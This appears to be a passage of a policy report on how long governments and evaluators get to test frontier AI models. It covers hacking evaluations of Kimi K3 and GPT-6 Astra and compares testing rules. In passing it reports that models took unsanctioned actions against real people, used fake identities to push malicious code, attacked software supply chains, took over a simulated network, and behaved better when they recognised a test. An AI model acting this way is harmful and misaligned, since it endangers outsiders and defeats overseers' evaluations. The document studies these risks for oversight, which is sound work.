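The Decoder suggests that K3's weakness was real and came from its training. An adviser to the US government had accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one, in this case Anthropic's. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained this way would have seen little material on advanced hacking. This explanation is possible, but the weakness may be smaller than the comparison with the leading models implies. Artificial Analysis rated K3 as comparable overall to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which scored 38% and 41% on ExploitBench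 in CAISI's report on GLM-5.2. K3 was therefore 6 to 9 points behind models of similar general ability, or a little more if the change of set-up raised its score as it seems to have raised GLM-5.2's.

Moonshot provided better evidence that the July result was a lower bound. On 23 October, 99 days after K3 appeared, it unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro, with weights due on 4 November. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes it as a further-trained version of K3 that excels at software security, among other things. Anyone who had downloaded K3 could in principle have trained it further too, although few people have Moonshot's staff and computers. The relevant ability of an open-weight model therefore includes what others can add after release, which no test of the original version measures.

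### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI's July study estimated the lead that defenders have by comparing each open-weight model with closed models that scored about the same and counting the months between their release dates. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI concluded that open models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

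The lower end of the range has better evidence behind it, because AISI has many short tasks and few simulated networks. Both ends depend on elicitation. If better prompts had raised GLM-5.2 to the level of a closed model released two months after the one it matched, the four-month gap would have been two months.

Closed models also made an unusually large jump in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would match that jump equally quickly. K3's one success on The Last Ones is an early hint that they may. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete that network, in April, and the open-weight K3 followed about three months later. On ExploitBench, K3 was much further behind, scoring 32% against the 57% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview.

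The gap gives a company that runs its own network time to fix its weak points after the strongest closed models have shown which attacks are possible. The attacks will also get cheaper. AISI estimated that a full run on The Last Ones costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

### The August update and the missing second report

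UK AISI and CAISI updated the K3 assessment on 12 August, 16 days after the weights came out. They don't say what they changed, but the main results are the same figures The Decoder reported in July. The August version still rests on the same two tests and still describes the weights as due by 27 July. The agencies had also edited the page within hours of first posting it, without saying why.

AISI had announced that it would test K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once it could download the weights. By late October, AISI's blog listed no further report on K3. AISI may have run the tests and kept the results private, or moved on to newer models. The word "preliminary" in the title implied that a second stage would follow, but no date was set for it, whereas the IASC's report is due two weeks after a disaster.

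Earlier assessments of Chinese open-weight models took longer and covered more.

| Model | Weights public | Assessment | Days after the model's release | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 | Hacking, software, science, mathematics, censorship |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Dated 8 July 2026 | 22 | Hacking, software, science, mathematics, safeguards, resistance to hijacking |
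| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 | Hacking |

The GLM-5.2 report probably took longer than its date suggests, because it quotes the developer's market value as of 17 July, 31 days after the release. The extra weeks let CAISI check its installation of GLM-5.2 by reproducing two of the developer's own results, which guards against a faulty set-up that makes a model look weak. With Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI could also report that, a month after release, a tenth as many people had downloaded the model as had downloaded the older DeepSeek R1 at the same point.

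But the K3 result was the only one of the three published before the model's weights. By covering only hacking, the agencies released their findings while Moonshot could still act on them. That was a reasonable trade, though it left no public test of biology, where CAISI had found GLM-5.2 more likely to answer sensitive questions than the US models it tested.

### GPT-6 Astra and the hardest test network

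OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra on its own servers, so a late finding could still change how people used it. In early August 2026, before the release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the top level of danger in its Preparedness Framework. A model is Critical for hacking if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Mathrubhumi (2026) reports that OpenAI unveiled the model on 3 September as the first to reach that level.

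AISI published its evidence on the second ability 89 days later, on 1 December. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with stronger security than The Last Ones. Unlike in The Last Ones, AISI planted no route for attackers. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

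| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to succeed | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra stopped early because of an unrelated technical fault. Neither model failed in its 11 or 12 runs, and the 95% confidence intervals for their success rates start at 72% and 74%, so both can beat this network reliably. AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

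The conditions made the attack easier in several ways, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out:

- AISI tested the models without the hacking safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions.
- The network had automatic security controls, but no security team was watching or responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, although they still had no passwords.
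- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems.

It also had no real users, who in an actual company can be tricked into giving attackers access, and the models could not use the internet. Both conditions probably made the task harder.

Because of the setup error, AISI treats the models as having started from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker were already inside the network. The runs therefore show that both models can take over a hardened network from a foothold, but not whether they could have broken in from outside. AISI describes its findings as a floor on the models' abilities. That is fair for attacks that begin inside a network, but the error could have made the models look more capable of breaking in from outside than they are. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

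AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating. The result supports that rating for a network that nobody is defending. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test of the model, found almost no progress in evading detection, with a success rate of 52% compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A live security team might therefore have caught GPT-6 Astra in some of the 11 runs.

### What a test in the first week could have found

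If Zero Energy had been ready on 3 September, AISI could have had a clear answer within days. It could have started a dozen runs at once, and half of the successful ones would have finished within 43 hours. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release on 17 November, but it doesn't get pre-release access to every model.

The network was probably not ready. It took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI began its series of harder networks after Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April, so September is the earliest likely date. In the first week, AISI would have had The Last Ones, which several models had already completed, and public tests such as ExploitBench, on which OpenAI reported a score of 100% at the launch. A perfect score doesn't show the limit of a model's ability. METR had the same problem with Mythos 5, when it ran out of harder tasks.

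Irregular did have harder targets. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all of its simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Irregular judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But it observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Anyone who took that in September as proof that the model couldn't carry out such attacks would have had to change their mind in December. AISI's results don't contradict Irregular's, because "hardened" has no standard meaning and the models in AISI's tests started with a foothold.

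OpenAI's own early judgement held up better. In August it had only preliminary tests, and because these did not rule out the danger, it chose to be cautious. By the launch it had rated the model Critical, and it first gave access to a limited number of organisations, then widened it over the following days. AISI's later evidence gave no reason to lower the rating. If it had, the company could have loosened its restrictions without losing much.

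Some dangers also need a different kind of test. On 28 September, 25 days after the launch, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In such an attack, the model reaches its target by tampering with software the target relies on, as Mythos 5 had done with a public software library. Zero Energy tests ability, so no number of runs on it would have revealed how often the model attacks outsiders without permission.

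## Testing periods set by rules and proposals

AISI and CAISI had a week with Kimi K3 because Moonshot had already announced when it would publish the weights. Outside evaluators of American models have likewise had to work within the companies' launch schedules. Since 2025, governments, companies and researchers have tried to set the testing period in advance. They disagree about how long it should be and what has to wait until testing ends.

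### The American order and its unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

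The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the order covers, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. The order provides only for tests of hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

Under the order, the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets them. News reports usually describe this as up to 30 days before release. Suppose a company plans to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 October and to everyone else on 15 October. The government could have it from 1 September, 44 days before the public. But 30 days is a maximum, so a company that handed the model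 over on 28 September would also be following the order. The length was contested from the start. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14.

The order also rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence. If testers found a serious danger on day 29, they could ask the company to wait, but the order gives them no power to force it to. The government does have other powers. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* mentions that the government placed export controls on Claude Fable to delay its deployment. Companies that remember this may not treat a voluntary request as entirely optional.

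Officials finished the framework by the deadline, a White House official told Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. They did not publish it, and it was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Most of what the public knows comes from people who spoke to reporters. In Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, they describe these terms:

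- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security, though one source said that officials had not clearly defined either condition.
- Companies should submit a version as close to launch as possible.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the company limits its own employees' use of it.

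Testing a version that is nearly ready for launch avoids the problem METR had with early checkpoints, since officials see the guardrails that users will get. But it leaves the company little time to retrain the model if something is wrong. The limit on employees' use would be unusual, because most testing rules don't cover what a company does with a model before release. However, staff may have already used earlier versions for weeks by the time the near-final version is ready.

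*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption for open-weight models, which is harder to defend on safety grounds because it leaves out the one kind of release that nobody can undo. The US government could not have made Moonshot submit K3 anyway, but the exemption applies to American developers too. Some of them dislike it because they fear that customers will prefer closed models with the government's approval.

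Critics have focused on the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argued that a rulebook doesn't work if only the companies know what is in it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres check the evaluation standards, and that the government publish its criteria for trusted partners. Keeping the test tasks secret prevents developers from training models on them, but that doesn't justify keeping the rules on timing and coverage secret.

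### Twenty business days in Europe

The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to an official minimum. Appendix 3.4, as miclchen quotes it, calls "at least 20 business days" of testing "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Systemic risks are the large-scale dangers that the most capable models may pose. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluators, describes at least 20 business days as "often necessary" to complete the stages of an evaluation, but only for substantially new systems.

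The European minimum of twenty business days is four weeks, nearly the same as the American maximum of 30 days. METR's ten working days with Mythos 5.1 would satisfy the American order but reach only half the European minimum. The word "most" lets a company argue that a particular test needs less time, and some tests do, such as an automated test that runs in three days and would be no more informative after another three weeks.

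The Code separately exempts some companies from outside testing. According to the article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can do without independent evaluators if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The first exemption is circular in the same way as Anthropic's lighter process for Opus 5. The second could apply quite often, because few organisations do this work and a company that asks at short notice may find them all busy.

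The Code is voluntary. *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes it as a tool that helps companies show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. A company that gives its testers one week therefore doesn't break a law about testing time, but it may find it harder to show that it complied with the Act. Companies that follow the Code must also submit a safety report before release and update it as the risks change, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

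The European Commission can also test models itself, under rules that took effect on 10 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* lists what the rules cover, including how companies must provide access, how the Commission appoints independent experts, and how it runs proceedings that may end in a fine. The Commission can therefore reassess a model later even if the company objects, but it has to decide to do so.

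### Waiting before internal use

The order and the Code mainly cover what happens before a model leaves the company. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that this is too late for some dangers, because while the company is still testing a model, employees could misuse it, thieves could steal its weights, or the model itself could misbehave.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes requiring companies to wait before their own staff use a model. The company would file a hash of each checkpoint, a short code computed from its exact weights, with an auditor, who could then detect whether the company later swapped in a different version. For a fixed number of calendar days after filing, the company could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might need to rise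 to as many as 90, because some problems take longer to find, such as those that appear when many agents work together or when a model remembers earlier tasks.

Suppose a company files a new checkpoint every five days and staff must wait 10 days before using each one. They still get a new version every five days, but it is always at least 10 days old. With a 90-day wait, about 18 checkpoints would be under test at any time. Testers could not examine all of them thoroughly, so they would probably study a few and check the others for differences.

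The wait would apply to a whole family of models as soon as any checkpoint in it was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A minimum capability threshold would exempt harmless models, and a company that wrongly claimed an exemption would pay a penalty. Companies could keep training a checkpoint during its wait. In annawang's view, requiring companies to stop training as well would give them a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

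If a harmful model is already causing damage and the company has just trained one that could stop it, an emergency exception lets the auditor release that checkpoint early for that purpose only. A standards body or the legislature then confirms or revokes the permission. This limit is sensible, but it means the exception doesn't cover ordinary improvements. If the old checkpoint tended to delete colleagues' files and a new one fixed this, staff would still have to use the old one until the wait was over.

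Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a waiting period mainly to slow AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes speed limits among five principles for future legislation. Under the proposal, as described in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not apply the model to research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

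That is much longer than the 24-hour block on Mythos Preview in February, but it restricts less. As worded, the new commitment would let staff use a model for other work from the first day, including maintenance of the company's own systems, where a careless agent can do a lot of damage. The wording also leaves unclear whether staff may use unfinished versions for capability research while training continues.

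Gould and Bostock tested the waiting periods in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock count this against the proposal, since Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. Häggström, who wants development to stop, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. But a small delay to research would be an advantage for anyone who wants the waiting period for testing.

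### Disclosure without a testing period

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets no testing period. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that under the act, companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies can check their claims. New York and Illinois have similar laws. The reasoning is that legislators who fix detailed rules too early may be stuck with bad ones, while disclosure gives them evidence for better rules later.

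A company could test a model for one day, report this accurately, and break no rule about testing time. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes a warning that "transparency alone is insufficient" from the California policy report that first proposed the "trust but verify" approach. The California report's example was the tobacco industry, which distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. Anthropic has supported the state disclosure laws, but it also argues in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency is no longer enough.

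Disclosure could still help settle how long testing should take. Publishing the dates on which each evaluator got access and finished testing would cost companies almost nothing. If every company had to do so, researchers could compare short testing periods with long ones and see which dangers evaluators missed in the short ones.

### A fixed minimum or a flexible period

| Rule or proposal | Time | What has to wait | Status |
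|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days | Release to trusted partners | Voluntary |
| EU Code of Practice | At least 20 business days for most tests | No fixed event, but a safety report is due before release | Voluntary, supports compliance with a binding law |
| annawang | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | All internal use except safety testing | Proposal |
| Amodei | 60 to 90 days | Use in AI research | Proposal |
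| Anthropic's commitment | 14 days | Use in research to improve capabilities | Voluntary experiment |
| SB 53 | None | Nothing | Law |

A fixed minimum is most useful when a company is in a hurry. Staff who want two more days of testing have to argue with colleagues who want to launch, and they will often lose if they can't yet point to a problem. With a legal minimum, they don't need to have that argument. If the minimum also binds the company's rivals, waiting puts the company at less of a disadvantage. Evaluators can plan their staffing around the minimum, and an auditor can check a date much more easily than the quality of a test.

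The weakness of a minimum testing period is that it guarantees only time. A company could wait the full 10 days while a usage cap blocked its testers for most of that period. Even with good access, extra days would not have given Anthropic's 24-hour check the variety of tasks it lacked. A minimum may also become the normal length, because a tester who asks for an eleventh day has to explain why the ten required by law were not enough. These are reasons to specify access as well as time, but not very good reasons to have no minimum.

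Supporters of a flexible period point out that models differ in risk. A small update to a weak model doesn't need the same four weeks as a model that can take over a company network. And if the company retrains the model on day 18, much of the evidence from the first 17 days may no longer apply. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* would therefore tie the delay to the developer's safety case, the argument and evidence that a model is safe enough to deploy. Auditors would clear a model with a strong safety case and hold back one with a weak case until the developer had improved it. OpenAI has adopted a condition of this kind for its Astra model, which must undergo an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company.

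But a flexible testing period requires someone to decide how risky a model is before anyone has tested it thoroughly. If that person works for the company, the pressure to launch affects that decision too, and if the first tests miss the danger, the testing period will be too short. Anthropic's check in February was also a condition, and Mythos Preview met it.

A company could combine the two approaches by keeping every substantially more capable model out of use for a fixed period, then allowing its use only if evaluators had completed certain tests and found nothing that required further testing. The fixed period would protect evaluators from pressure to meet a launch date, and the condition would stop the company from letting the period pass without doing the tests. This seems better than either approach alone, although nobody has good evidence on whether the period should be 10 days or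 60.

AI Futures Notes warns against delaying a model's public release without also delaying its development and internal use. If only the release is delayed, the company can spend the extra weeks using the model to build a stronger one, and outsiders know less about what AI can do.

### Whether Britain can test before the United States has finished

These rules mostly set how long a tester should have, but don't cover what happens when two governments want to test a model in the same weeks. AISI used to get early access to Anthropic's models. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2025 Anthropic described giving government researchers models at several stages of development, along with internal security information, and using their findings to improve its defences. A year later, Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos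 5.1 before its release.

The next refusal came from higher up. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, summarises the positions:

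- **The US government** wanted to review the models before international partners saw them. A senior official explained that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.
- **OpenAI and Anthropic** had not replied to requests for confirmation when Kelly's article appeared.

The British government's comment dates from the earlier dispute over Mythos 5.1. The Cabinet Office avoided the question of whether AISI had lost access, and said that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

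The official's account fits what happened with Mythos 5, which AISI tested after an American review had restricted the model to selected US organisations. It might also explain the refusal over Mythos 5.1, but there is another possible reason. AISI had recently reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI models, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of its 122 hacking test runs. One agent invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the companies' hacking safeguards. Anthropic then paused some outside hacking evaluations, though Ticong doesn't report that this was why AISI didn't get to test Mythos 5.1.

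Executive Order 14409 doesn't mention foreign governments. If AISI counts as one of the "other trusted partners", the order's wording would put the American review first, but officials have not published the framework that might settle this. Politico reported that the request was for a delay, not a ban. Because the models were already public by then, AISI seems to have lost the chance to influence the launch, though it could still test the public versions with their guardrails on. AISI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days before its release in November.

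Every testing period is harder to protect when agencies test one after another. If the American review took its full 30 days and AISI then took the 20 business days that the European Code recommends, a company would have to hold its model back for about 58 days. If the two agencies worked at the same time, as they did on Kimi K3, 30 days would be enough for both. A company that expects a rival to launch next month is unlikely to wait 58 days voluntarily, so the agency that goes second will probably lose most of its time.

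## What humanitarian practice offers and where the comparison fails

Evaluators have to decide what to test, when to reassess and how much error to accept, however long the testing period is. The table compares the four humanitarian cases with four AI assessments.

| Case | First finding | Evidence | Claim it allows | Next scheduled review | Accepted error | Who controls access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
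| UN joint assessment (MIRA) | 72 hours | Existing data, then visits to chosen communities | Which areas, groups and kinds of aid come first | Two weeks after the disaster | "Good enough", no figure | Government, but damaged roads often decide |
| 33 × 6 malnutrition survey | About two days of fieldwork in a small area | 198 children in randomly chosen villages | Malnutrition is above or below 10% | None | Misses about 6% of districts at 10%, flags 12% at 5% | Authorities or armed groups |
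| START triage | Under a minute | Up to four checks | Order of treatment | On the way to hospital | Usual targets: 5% under-triage, 25–35% over-triage | The rescuers |
| Famine review, Gaza, August 2025 | 18 days | Phone survey, clinic measurements, food deliveries | Famine with reasonable evidence, up to a stated date | None | No figure | The warring parties |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 24 hours | About a dozen lines of testing | Staff may use it as an agent | None | No figure | Anthropic |
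| METR, Mythos 5.1 | 10 working days | Company information and three tasks | It probably can't automate long research projects | None for the model | No figure | Anthropic |
| AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 | 7 days after launch | Two hacking tests | Preliminary comparison of hacking ability | Announced without a date | No figure | Moonshot, until the weights came out |
| AISI, GPT-6 Astra | 25 days after launch, 89 for the hardest network | Simulated attacks | It can take over an undefended network from inside | None | No figure | OpenAI |

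The humanitarian methods and the AI assessments hardly differ in speed, but they differ more in the last two columns. Two of the humanitarian methods come with error rates, and none of the AI assessments does. In every AI case, the company that made the model controlled access to it, at least at first. But the humanitarian rules don't guarantee success. The Haiyan report came late, and few trauma systems meet their targets.

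### Sampling without a list of uses

A survey team can draw a random sample from a list of villages. Testers have no comparable list to sample from, because nobody can list everything that people will ask of a model or every situation an agent will get into.

Records of past use come closest, because a company can sample its own logs at random and the result will hold for the users and models of that period. Outsiders have only the conversations people have published. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 333 records of real use this way and warn that these records probably don't match any company's actual traffic. The choice of records also mattered, because every model used as a judge scored conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, and differences of this kind were large enough to change the judges' ranking. A nutrition survey would have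 a similar problem if its list of villages came from one charity's files.

Testers can also construct a list of situations to sample from. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models would sabotage safety research. They built their scenarios from four factors: the purpose of the research, the task, whether the research concerned the model itself, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. Testers could draw combinations of these factors at random, but the results would cover only situations the team had thought of. The team also chose some of the research purposes to provoke unusual behaviour, based on how earlier versions of the models had reacted.

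Choosing the most revealing tests is purposive sampling, which is much closer to a MIRA team's site visits than to a survey. It is the right approach for misuse because attackers also choose their requests and need only one that works. A random sample of ordinary requests would use up most of a short access window on topics such as homework and recipes.

Agencies know a typhoon's path and roughly where the damage should be worst, so if those areas are fine, they can reasonably assume that other areas are too. Testers can't assume that a model which passes the hardest tests is safe everywhere else, because they don't know where its worst failures are likely to be. In its 24-hour check, for example, Anthropic looked for stolen weights and missed the carelessness that later shut down colleagues' evaluations.

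So testers can adopt MIRA's site-selection rules but not the survey percentages. MIRA teams include places about which little is known, and AI testers could similarly reserve part of a short testing window for uses that nobody has examined. Random sampling becomes possible once people are using the model and the company can sample the logs.

### Fixed dates and triggers

MIRA requires a second report regardless of what the first one found. The Famine Review Committee, by contrast, reviewed Gaza again when an alert or new data warranted it. Most reassessments of AI models likewise follow a new version or an incident.

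UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after agents acted against real people during one of its evaluations. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI then tightened the agents' internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests, and by 1 October it could resume most of its testing. OpenAI revised a finding even faster. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

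Triggers allow a quick response only if somebody notices them. Anthropic did not find its January 2026 break-in until August, while collecting transcripts for another purpose.

Fixed dates have the opposite weakness, because new models can come out between reviews. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, recommends using both. Evaluators with access similar to an employee's would assess the company continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and have a clear way to escalate urgent findings. This seems the best available arrangement, but it would probably make evaluators less independent, since people who work inside a company for years may find it harder to criticise. The famine committee reduces that risk by using specialists who took no part in the original analysis.

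### No published miss rate

No AI company, government tester or independent evaluator appears to have published a miss rate it is willing to accept. OpenAI sets danger thresholds in advance, and METR, AISI and CAISI give confidence intervals, but neither is a miss rate.

The European Code of Practice comes a little closer. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) notes that the Code requires companies to allow for the limits of their assessments by including safety margins when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. But a company could lower its limit from 10 solved tasks to 8 and call that a margin, without knowing whether the new limit would miss one dangerous model in five or one in fifty.

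*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, beginning with "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". The committee wants the government to define these and answer to Parliament for its decisions. In trauma care, the surgeons' professional body set the targets. Letting the AI industry set its own is harder to defend because most of the people at risk are not the companies' customers.

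The number is also missing because testers get no later record of which dangerous abilities a model had. Researchers in Ontario could count under-triage from hospital records, which later showed who had been severely injured. A dangerous ability that testers miss stays unknown until someone finds or uses it.

Testers could address this by planting cases. AISI has used an auditing game to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging. In such a game, one team prepares models that hide an ability and another tries to find them, so the organisers know the right answers and can count the misses. The resulting miss rate would hold only for the kinds of hiding the first team thought of. Triage drills have the same limitation, and responders did far better in them than at the train crash. A rough rate from planted models would still be more informative than none. Even without one, evaluators could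 say before testing which mistake they consider worse.

### When the model recognises the test

A child's weight doesn't change because a nurse is measuring it. Families may exaggerate their hunger in the hope of aid, but not all to the same degree. Every run of an AI test, however, uses the same model. If that model recognises tests and behaves better in them, all the runs are wrong in the same direction, and adding runs doesn't correct the error.

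Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. Li and colleagues asked 12 models to classify 746 records from tests and real use. They scored each model by how reliably it ranked a test above a real conversation, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each of the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models scored higher than its predecessor. Because the researchers asked directly, the scores are closer to an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, and they don't show whether it would act on what it noticed.

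Souly and colleagues counted how often models mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test. When the models could reason before answering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. AISI had built a realistic imitation of Claude Code for these tests. On ordinary tasks, the models could hardly distinguish it from AISI staff's real use of the tool. When shown one example of each, the best model was right 62% of the time. But the models still recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests, because the task revealed this even when the setting looked real. This is hard to fix because many of the dangers that worry testers arise in work that nobody yet gives to models.

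The best evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour comes from an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI on o3, a model from April 2025. When the researchers removed the parts of the model's written reasoning about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning into other runs, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. By the first comparison, a normal test would have found only a little over half of the covert behaviour. That ratio is not a sound basis for correcting another model's score, because it comes from one model in situations designed to tempt it.

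A model's written reasoning is also a poor guide to what it has noticed. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview wrote about being tested 0.8% of the time, while measurements of its internal activity showed signs of awareness 6.5% of the time. This makes a fall in written awareness hard to interpret. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo saw written awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may notice tests less often, or it may only write about them less.

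Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of AISI's 43 test runs with the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

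AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models detected that they were being tested. Repeating the same test can't show which explanation is right.

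Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness whenever they can only send a model requests and read its answers. This is a sensible default, provided that they discount good results more than bad ones. A clean record then gives little evidence that the model is safe, but a harmful action still counts against it.

Secondary data is more valuable for assessing an AI model than it is after a flood, because incident records, samples of real work and measurements of the model's internal activity do not depend on how the model answers an evaluator. IASC's advice to check important facts against three sources still applies, but three behaviour tests that the model can recognise as tests count as only one source.

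### Access, versions and open weights

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. The Commons committee adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or act when a government assessment is less favourable than their own.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out the security reasons companies also have for caution. Still, a company that decides what its assessors can see is more like an army that controls the road into a hungry town than a government whose roads have flooded. The company may also be able to veto the report, whereas the Famine Review Committee publishes its own conclusions.

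The committee's evidence grades would work under these conditions, and an AI evaluator could also publish what access it requested and what it received. A useful standard for the request is Apollo Research's proposal that outside evaluators should normally get whatever kinds of access the company's own testers used.

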